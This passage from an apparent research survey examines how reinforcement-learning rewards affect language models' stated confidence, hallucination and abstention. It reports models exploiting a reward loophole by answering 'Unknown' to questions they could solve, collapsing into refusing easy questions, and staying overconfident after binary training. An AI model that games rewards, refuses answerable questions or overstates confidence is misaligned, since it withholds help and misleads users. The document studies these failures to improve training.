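People also bring habits to a test that come from elsewhere than its scoring. Kalai and colleagues note that humans learn outside school the value of expressing uncertainty. In one of the film experiments, participants without AI advice declined 44% of the questions even though they had nothing to gain or lose. A model will do this only if it learned to during training. Students can also read the marking scheme and change their strategy before the first question, whereas a model that isn't told the scheme has to rely on the policy it learned in training.

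## Training experiments with stated confidence

Researchers can test whether the reward affects how sure a model sounds by training copies of one model on the same questions, asking each copy for an answer and a confidence, and varying only the reward. Damani and colleagues came close to this design by comparing the binary reward with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty for misstated confidence.

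### RLCR and the binary reward

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from the HotpotQA dataset. Each original question needs facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and neither from the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other tests covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

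| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, AUROC | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5, ranking answers by stated confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance.

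On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Both trained models got 37% or 38% of the questions wrong, so RLCR did not reduce the number of false answers. Its stated confidence was more realistic, which lets a reader or a program decide which answers to trust.

Training with the binary reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, an apparent improvement in calibration, but raised it on the other tests from 0.40 to 0.46. Both changes are consistent with a small rise in confidence everywhere. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. That was about 93% before training and about 100% after it, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests. The gap between confidence and accuracy still shrank on HotpotQA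 because accuracy rose by 23 points, but the gap grew on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed.

A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.60 when it is right 40% of the time and 0.37 when it is right 63% of the time. Its ECE improves as accuracy rises, even though its stated confidence never changes. The AUROC of 0.50 suggests that the binary-trained model behaved much like this, and Damani and colleagues found that nearly all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1.

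A low ECE can also make RLCR look better than it is. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave 62% confidence for every answer would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the binary-trained model. Most of that improvement therefore came from lowering overall confidence to a realistic level, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

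After binary training, the model still had information that could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. The average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, though these probabilities were far too high to use directly, with an ECE of 0.36. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the first one's answers, reached an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07.

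The researchers repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.9% with the binary reward and 72.7% with RLCR, but RLCR had a lower ECE (0.10, compared with 0.26). On other subjects, the binary reward raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.49, while RLCR lowered it to 0.25.

The two models differed in more than their reward. The researchers instructed the RLCR model to analyse in writing what might be wrong with its answer before stating a confidence. They gave the binary-trained model no such instruction and asked for its confidence only after it had answered. When they gave it RLCR's instructions at test time, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The instructions therefore explain little of the difference in calibration. But only the RLCR model had practised stating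 a confidence during training.

### Changing only the reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* removes that difference by having the model state a confidence from 0 to 100 during training under every reward, including the binary one. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above, with two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

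| Training and test data | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, binary | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, binary | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.317 | 0.024 |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.569 | 0.047 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | 42.0% | 41.7% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.551 | 0.064 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.335 | 0.123 |

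The two versions differ only in their reward, so this is strong evidence that rewarding honest confidence causes the improvement. Practice in stating a number is not enough, because the binary-trained model practiced just as much.

The binary-trained model didn't learn to lower its confidence on harder BigMath problems. It got 95% of the easiest third right and 32% of the hardest third, but its average confidence was 99% on both. The RLCR model was right about as often as the binary-trained model, but its average confidence was 86% on the easiest third and 50% on the hardest, where it got 31% right. So it was too cautious on easy problems and still overconfident on hard ones. These errors largely cancel in its overall ECE of 0.024, because ECE groups answers by stated confidence, and a group can mix easy and hard problems that the model can't tell apart.

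The same experiments include rewards between these two, one of which is strictly proper but penalizes misstated confidence only weakly. Under this reward, a model that is right two-thirds of the time and always claims certainty loses about 0.01 points per answer, compared with 0.11 under RLCR. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with no penalty, 18 points with the weak penalty and 2 points with RLCR. The weak penalty and RLCR have the same best response in theory, so the strength of the incentive matters in practice as well as its direction. The pattern was less regular among the stronger penalties and on some other datasets.

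Experiments with other rewards tested the warning that a large confidence penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer worthwhile. If the Brier term's weight in RLCR is doubled, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less on average than a useless answer with zero confidence. On the version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the weight reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% when both needed paragraphs were present, from 42% to 23% when one was missing, and from 20% to 10% when both were missing. The relative loss was greatest on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions it might have got right.

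The model didn't always learn to exploit this loophole during training. The doubled weight reduced accuracy almost to zero on DeepMath-103K but had no visible effect on BigMath, even though the model got fewer than a third of the hardest problems right. A log penalty scaled so that the loophole exists only when the chance of being right is below about 0.5% caused no clear loss of accuracy on any of the four datasets.

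A newer model, Qwen3-4B, gave a less extreme result on the questions with paragraphs removed. Its ECE was 0.377 with the binary reward and 0.152 with RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.74 even with the binary reward, so it still tended to state higher confidence when it was right. On DeepMath-103K, the model often produced output in the wrong format, which distorted its accuracy and makes that comparison hard to interpret.

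### Whether binary training makes models more confident

These comparisons show that models remain overconfident after training with a binary reward, but they don't show that the reward caused the overconfidence. The models were already overconfident when training began, and in theory the reward doesn't depend on the confidence they state.

In a third comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each response's reward with that prediction instead of a group average. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't sort answers into bins. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the calibration error was 0.330 before training, 0.223 after training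 with the binary reward and 0.032 with their version of the RLCR reward. On AIME 2025 the figures were 0.450, 0.301 and 0.077.

Calibration improved considerably under the binary reward here, almost entirely because accuracy rose, from 59% to about 71% on AIME 2024. The table shows the same check for all three sets of experiments, comparing each model before and after binary training. Average confidence is exact for Qwen2.5-3B and approximated for the other models by adding accuracy and calibration error.

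| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six other tests | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 16% → 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61% → 63% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BigMath | 25% → 67% | 0.70 → 0.32 | 95% → 99% |
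| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | 28% → 42% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 81% → 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 59% → 71% | 0.33 → 0.22 | 92% → 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | 29% → 36% | 0.63 → 0.56 | 92% → 92% |

Calibration error fell only where accuracy rose by more than average confidence did. Average confidence didn't fall noticeably in any row; it rose by a few points in most rows and by 16 points in one. Overconfidence in these models therefore comes mostly from before the binary training, and the binary reward contributes mainly by failing to correct it.

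The reward doesn't favour stating a higher confidence, so the rises still need an explanation. For Qwen2.5-3B, which stated a confidence in every response, one explanation is the effect that Ma and colleagues describe. Before reinforcement learning, this model already stated somewhat higher confidence when it was correct than when it was wrong, so rewarding correct answers would also have made high confidence more likely. This can't directly explain the rise in Qwen2.5-7B, which stated no confidence during binary training. That rise must be a side effect of learning to answer.

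Binary training does not always make stated confidence less informative. In the PPO experiments, AUROC on AIME 2024 rose from 0.79 to 0.88 with the binary reward and to 0.96 with the RLCR-type reward. The binary-trained model's confidence had become better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, though the model remained too confident in most of its answers.

This overconfidence matters if a program uses the stated confidence to decide which answers to show. Suppose it hides every answer with a confidence below 50%. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the program would correctly show a right answer or hide a wrong one for 39% of the binary-trained model's answers, barely more than the 36% it would get by showing them all. For the model trained with the RLCR-type reward, it would choose correctly 78% of the time.

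The critic's predictions can also serve as confidence estimates. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions, which for a binary reward is the Brier score. Wu and colleagues used its prediction at the end of each response as the confidence and measured a calibration error of 0.061 on BeyondAIME, compared with 0.177 for the model trained to state its confidence. Training with a binary reward can therefore produce a well-calibrated estimate as a by-product, but the estimate comes from a network that developers normally discard, and the binary reward does not train the model to state it.

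### Overconfidence from the training method

Bereket and Leskovec traced overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and this overconfidence arises even when the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule rather than a binary one.

Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening. The trainer samples four forecasts, two of 75% and two of 95%, and rewards each with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

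| | Event happens (75%) | Event does not happen (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "75%" | −0.288 | −1.386 | −0.562 |
| Reward for "95%" | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.787 |
| Advantage of "95%", without division | +0.118 | −0.805 | −0.113 |
| Advantage of "95%", with division | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

The honest forecast of 75% earns more on average than the forecast of 95%. Without division by the standard deviation, the forecast of 95% therefore has a negative average advantage, and training makes it less likely. The two rewards lie 0.118 above and below their mean if the event happens, and 0.805 above and below it if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both distances into 1, so a forecast's average advantage depends only on how often it earns the higher reward, not on how much higher that reward is. The forecast of 95% earns the higher reward whenever the event happens,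 which is 75% of the time, so training makes it more likely.

By the same reasoning, a forecast of 97% beats 95%, and 99% beats 97%. In any group with two different forecasts, the higher one wins more often if the event's true chance is above 50%, and the lower one does if it is below. The forecasts should therefore end up at 0% or 100%.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random true probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model that picked a number from 1% to 99% for each category. With standard GRPO, the model ended at 99% for every category above one half and at 1% for every category below it, and its ECE was 0.239. Without the division, ECE was 0.002. PPO and the related method RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, were also well calibrated. All the methods were equally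 accurate, because forecasts of 99% and 55% both count as "yes".

The effect also appeared in a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec used results from a large laboratory experiment to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. On genes the model had not seen in training, ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was 67% and 68%, respectively.

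This is a serious alternative explanation for overconfidence after GRPO training, since a model can become overconfident this way even under a reward designed to prevent it. A trainer who replaces the binary reward with RLCR but keeps the division could get a poor result and wrongly blame the new reward.

But this mechanism doesn't explain the differences between rewards in the experiments above. Damani and colleagues left out the division, which was also absent from the comparison with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues used PPO for both the binary and the RLCR-type reward. The mechanism also requires a reward that depends on the stated confidence, and a purely binary reward doesn't depend on it. Bereket and Leskovec found a second cause of overconfidence, but they didn't test a binary reward, so their results don't rule out the first.

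With three or more possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious, as Ye and colleagues proved. Suppose three candidates have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. Half of the sampled forecasts give them 40%, 30% and 30%, and the other half give each of them one third. The first forecast is closer to the truth and has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.650 compared with 0.667 (adding up the squared errors for all three candidates). But it scores better only when the favourite wins, which happens 45% of the time, so training with the division favours the forecast of equal chances. A bolder forecast tends to score better more often than a cautious one when the favourite's chance is above one half. This is always true when two outcomes have unequal chances, but often false with three outcomes.

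In their own experiments, however, the distortion was again toward overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without the division. The division made the forecasts worse under both the Brier and the log score but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. The overconfidence result extends Bereket and Leskovec's finding to a much larger model, and excessive caution remains a theoretical possibility.

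### Other subjects, longer answers and larger models

The training mostly used questions in one subject, so its effect on hallucination also depends on how well the learned doubt carries over to other subjects. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions are much closer to the birthday example. The model answered only about 6% correctly, both before and after training, but its average confidence fell from about 88% to about 52%, again estimated from accuracy and calibration error. This is a large improvement, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but a model that is right 6% of the time should be far less confident than 52%. The critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME, but on SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the stated confidence.

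RLCR generalized better from HotpotQA to other tests, but its ECE of 0.21 on them is still high. Damani and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when they sampled it repeatedly on the same question. On unfamiliar subjects, the confidences of the different answers often added up to more than 100%, which can't be right if only one answer is correct.

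The comparisons with a binary reward are also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest released models. A larger model might know more about its own chances of being right and so gain more from a calibration reward, or it might start out better calibrated and gain less. The forecasting experiments with GLM-4.5-Air suggest that proper scoring rules can work at a larger scale, since training without the division reduced its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. But those experiments didn't include a version trained with a binary reward, so they can't show what difference the choice of reward makes at that size.

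Most of these experiments also used questions with one short answer, whereas people often ask models for explanations that contain many claims. Wu and colleagues came closer to this case by having their model state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. The reward still depended only on the final answer. The lowest confidence among the steps counted as the confidence of the whole solution, which encouraged the model to identify the step most likely to be wrong. GPT-5 then judged whether each step was correct. Calibration error over the steps fell from 0.456 to 0.258, and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

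Even here, a program could check the final answer. A biography or a medical explanation has no single final answer to compare with a reference, so a trainer would first need a reliable way to grade its individual claims.

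## Training experiments in which the model may abstain

In the experiments on stated confidence, researchers asked the model to answer every question, so the results couldn't show whether a binary reward teaches a model to stop abstaining. Other researchers accepted "I don't know" as a response and counted how often models gave it before and after training.

### What binary training does to abstention

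In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. Their binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is the usual binary reward on a different scale. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with rewards of 1 and 0 on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

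The table compares each model before and after binary training. The first two rows are averages over Wei and colleagues' four tests, on which the models answered from memory. The last two rows are Gao and colleagues' results on Natural Questions.

| Test | Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four factual tests | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% → 0.0% | 32.1% → 36.7% | 53.1% → 63.3% |
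| Four factual tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% → 0.8% | 22.7% → 28.6% | 61.4% → 70.6% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 38.7% → 56.3% | 55.3% → 43.7% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% → 0.0% | 23.0% → 37.0% | 44.5% → 63.0% |

Abstention almost disappeared in every row, as expected under a reward that favors guessing. The share of wrong answers rose in three rows and fell in one. It rises when abstentions fall by more than right answers increase. Llama seldom abstained on Natural Questions before training and learned to answer many more of them correctly, so its wrong answers fell by almost 12 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points. Binary training can therefore increase hallucination as well as preserve it, depending on how often the model abstained before training and how many more questions it learns to answer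 correctly.

Binary training also weakened majority voting, which depends on variation in a model's answers. Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and kept the most common one. Before training, Llama made fewer errors and abstained more often as they sampled more responses. After binary training, it almost never abstained however many they sampled, and with large samples it could make more errors than the original model.

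Training without any reward can have the same effect. Both groups also trained the models to imitate reference answers, and abstention again fell to zero. The reference answers never included "I don't know", so the models learned not to write it.

Binary training also reduced abstention on subjects outside the training data. Gao and colleagues' Qwen model originally abstained on 21.8% of a set of biomedical questions and 5.8% of a set of reasoning problems. After binary training on Natural Questions alone, those rates fell to 0% and 0.1%. These experiments didn't test whether binary training on mathematics and code also makes a model abstain less on factual questions about people.

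*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) studied mathematics. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), it found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable problems. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored refusals. This remedy requires the trainer to know which problems have no answer, and it doesn't directly cover problems that have an answer the model can't find.

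### Paying models to abstain

Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. Gao and colleagues trained with the same reward for comparison.

| Test | Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
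| Four factual tests | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% |
| Four factual tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 75% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 70% |

These models differ from the binary-trained ones only in their reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the payoff for abstaining controls how often a model abstains. The models also abstained selectively, since between 27% and 41% of their answers were right before training and at least 59% were right afterwards.

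Three-way training also reduced the number of correct answers. Qwen answered 23.0% of Natural Questions correctly before training, 37.0% after binary training, and only 11.9% after three-way training. With a threshold of 50%, a model always loses some correct answers. An ideal model would still answer the questions it reliably gets right, but these totals don't show whether Qwen did.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several rewards for abstaining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. Their questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, to which they added "I don't know". They trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B.

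| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. Qwen's abstentions increased gradually, while Granite went from answering nearly every question to answering none. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but this contrast between the models is too large to be chance.

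The reward for abstaining had no effect when the model almost never abstained to begin with. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. If each group had eight responses, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so the reward for abstaining would rarely be applied. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added an earlier training stage, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. It got 35% right, compared with 46% for the original model.

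A reward with only two values can also restore abstention if it doesn't group abstentions with errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a program compare each response with documents from the web. A response earned 1 if the program found no contradiction and 0 if it found one. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned 1, like a correct answer. They call this reward Binary RAR, for retrieval-augmented reward, and used it to train Qwen3-8B on requests from real chatbot conversations.

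On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and abstentions rose from about 8% to 55.2%. Right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. When the researchers told the model to give its best guess, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before, so it had not lost knowledge.

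The same reward also worked on longer texts. In short biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 because the model stopped making most of its false claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

In theory, this reward sets the answering threshold at 100%. Training didn't go that far, but a similar problem appeared when Chen and colleagues penalized departures from the original model too weakly. The trained model then wrote very short, uninformative responses with few facts to contradict.

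Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) reported an even clearer failure in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which introduced Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each error penalty. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, one model abstained too much for a while before recovering, and another, trained with a harsher penalty, abstained on everything.

### Why an error penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that gradient training can produce a model that abstains on every question. Such a model violates the threshold rule, because it abstains even on questions it would almost certainly get right.

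In their simplified model, each question has a score v, and the model answers it with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). At a score of 0 it answers half the time, and at −7 about 0.1% of the time. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected gain from answering is m = q − (1 − q)L, which is positive exactly when q is above the answering threshold.

Trainers usually also subtract a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. If v₀ is the original score and β the strength of this penalty, training changes v in proportion to

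σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the KL penalty's pull back toward the original model. The factor in front multiplies both terms and equals 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. A model that almost never answers therefore learns about 250 times more slowly than one that answers half the time, and the KL penalty, which many trainers rely on to prevent such drift, weakens by the same factor.

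This factor slows learning but doesn't determine its direction. If every question had an independent score, training would bring each score to v₀ + m/β. With a small β, the model would answer questions whose m is positive and abstain on the others, as the threshold rule requires.

A language model, however, uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update can lower many scores at once. Suppose the error penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering a 90% question gains 0.45 points on average, while answering a 20% question loses 3.4. An update that makes the model more reluctant to answer anything therefore raises the average reward, even though the model also answers fewer of the 90% questions.

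To recover, the model has to learn to raise the scores of the easier questions separately, which it can do by responding more strongly to an internal signal of confidence. Assuming that this signal has a limited range, Che and colleagues show that once the model has nearly stopped answering, its response to the signal strengthens only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery is possible but can take extremely long.

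The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the models that the theory covers:

- answering every question must lose points on average, which means that the model's overall accuracy is below the answering threshold
- the questions must share a confidence signal with a limited range
- abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training

The proof also assumes a weak KL penalty, but typical values are weak enough. In the example above, suppose the model originally answers 88% of the time, whichever kind of question it gets. The KL penalty for moving to complete abstention is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, multiplied by β. With β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002 points per question, while the original policy loses about 1.3 points. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would become infinite at complete abstention and so keep the model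 answering at least occasionally, but trainers don't normally use that version.

The collapse is easy to miss during training. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the reward curve looks as if the model is learning.

### How GRPO can replace the penalty

GRPO creates another problem by dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. He et al. found that the size of the penalty then has no effect in groups with only two outcomes. Che et al. analyze the case where answers are so rare that a group contains at most one.

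In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, an error penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and seven zeros, with a mean of −1.125 and a standard deviation of about 2.98. The wrong answer's advantage is (−9 + 1.125)/2.98, or about −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the mean, the standard deviation and the wrong answer's reward are all one-ninth as large, so the advantage is still −2.65. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65.

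A right answer therefore counts as much as a wrong one, as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold becomes 50% whatever penalty the trainer chose. A penalty of 4.5, for example, should set the threshold at 82% and discourage answers when the model's chance of being right is lower. Training instead favours rare answers when that chance is between 50% and 82%.

The chosen penalty takes effect again when a group contains several answers. On these questions, training therefore lowers the answer rate when the model answers often and raises it when the model rarely answers, until the rate settles at about one answer per group. The rate thus depends on the group size, which is unrelated to how much harm an error does.

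Dividing by the standard deviation can also speed up a collapse. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most groups with an abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group, and the division makes that advantage equally large whether the reward favors abstaining slightly or strongly. The model can therefore learn to abstain before it learns to find more correct answers, which Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap". With the three-way reward and a batch size of 64, their model quickly reached 100% abstention. Every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

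### Models that refuse questions they can answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything lost points on average. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They trained it with RLOO because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division couldn't cause a collapse.

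They then measured the model on 500 easy questions that it had not seen in training. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and later to at most 0.00002. Yet it still got 94% to 97% of them right when the researchers forced it to answer.

In a control experiment, the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties for errors on hard questions had therefore taught the model to refuse easy ones in the original run. In the collapsed model, the reward and the KL penalty both gave practically no training signal on whether to answer, as the theory predicts.

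A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although it still refused some of the easy questions at the end. This supports the prediction that recovery is possible but late.

The forced choice between two markers makes these experiments precise but unlike ordinary use, where a model can refuse in many ways and at any point in its response. Bottman and Oblomkov used a more natural set-up, in which they told Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and to end with either a number or "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost L points.

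Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, answering every question earns zero reward on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would keep answering if the penalty was below this critical value and stop if it was above. They trained without dividing by the standard deviation and tested each model on 500 new problems after 100 steps.

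| Error penalty L | Relative to the critical penalty | Answering threshold | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | four times | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

As the penalty rose, the model mostly switched from answering to abstaining on all problems together, whereas a model that followed the threshold rule would abstain on the hardest problems first and then on progressively easier ones. At the two lowest penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its chance of being correct before training had been below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

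In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model kept answering, apparently against the prediction, because its accuracy rose during training. Within 40 steps, it was right on more than 75% of the training problems it answered, enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving at a task and giving it up. At four times the critical penalty, the model's accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the 90% it needed, and it stopped answering.

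In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model abstained more often on harder problems. It abstained on 11% of the problems that it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. So the model could tell harder problems from easier ones to some extent, but it hardly learned to use this ability to decide when to abstain.

Another of their experiments shows why a model might change its behavior on all problems at once. They trained a model to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules, and measured how far an update on one kind of problem would move its verdict on others. Before reinforcement learning, verdicts on problems whose conclusion did not follow moved about as much after an update on a problem whose conclusion did follow as after an update on another problem of their own kind. Each update seemed to shift a single bias shared by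 all the problems. Che and colleagues assume something similar, though for a different task.

### Why some runs worked and others collapsed

Whether answering everything gains or loses points explains much of the difference between the successes and the collapses. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, Granite originally got 46.8% of the medical questions right. It kept answering at the two thresholds below that accuracy, 25% and 37.5%. At the two above it, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions (50% threshold) and 100% (65% threshold). Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, and never abstained on more than 41%.

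Che and colleagues make a similar argument about TruthRL. They suggest that its training data may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining, which is plausible when the model can read relevant documents. They also point out that TruthRL used an error penalty of 1, so GRPO's tendency to turn every penalty into 1 did no harm.

This doesn't fully explain Wei and colleagues' results. When their models answered from memory, most of their original answers were wrong, yet the trained models answered about a third to a half of the questions. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, answering everything would have lost points. But a collapse also requires other conditions. Larger models may have a better internal signal of what they know than the theory allows for, and their accuracy may rise during training, as it did on GSM8K.

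Binary RAR is harder to reconcile with the theory. Even an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.05 points less on average than abstaining. By Che and colleagues' formula, a KL penalty with β = 0.001, the value used for the 8-billion-parameter model, would let the score for answering fall by 0.05/0.001 = 50, so the model would almost never answer. Chen and colleagues' good result therefore probably depended on ending the training long before it reached its optimum. They stopped early whenever the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

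### Proposed repairs

Che and colleagues would take the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program hides the answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The reward is like RLCR's but has a larger bonus for a correct answer. Because the model always answers, its answer rate can't fall to zero, so the learning signal for its confidence doesn't fade in the same way. The threshold can also change later without retraining.

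In a simulation with an error penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions. A model trained with the penalty answered none, while one trained with a confidence report answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved, with the share of answers it would show rising from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small trained classifier to read its confidence from its internal activity, and didn't test whether the model could state that confidence in words, as RLCR requires.

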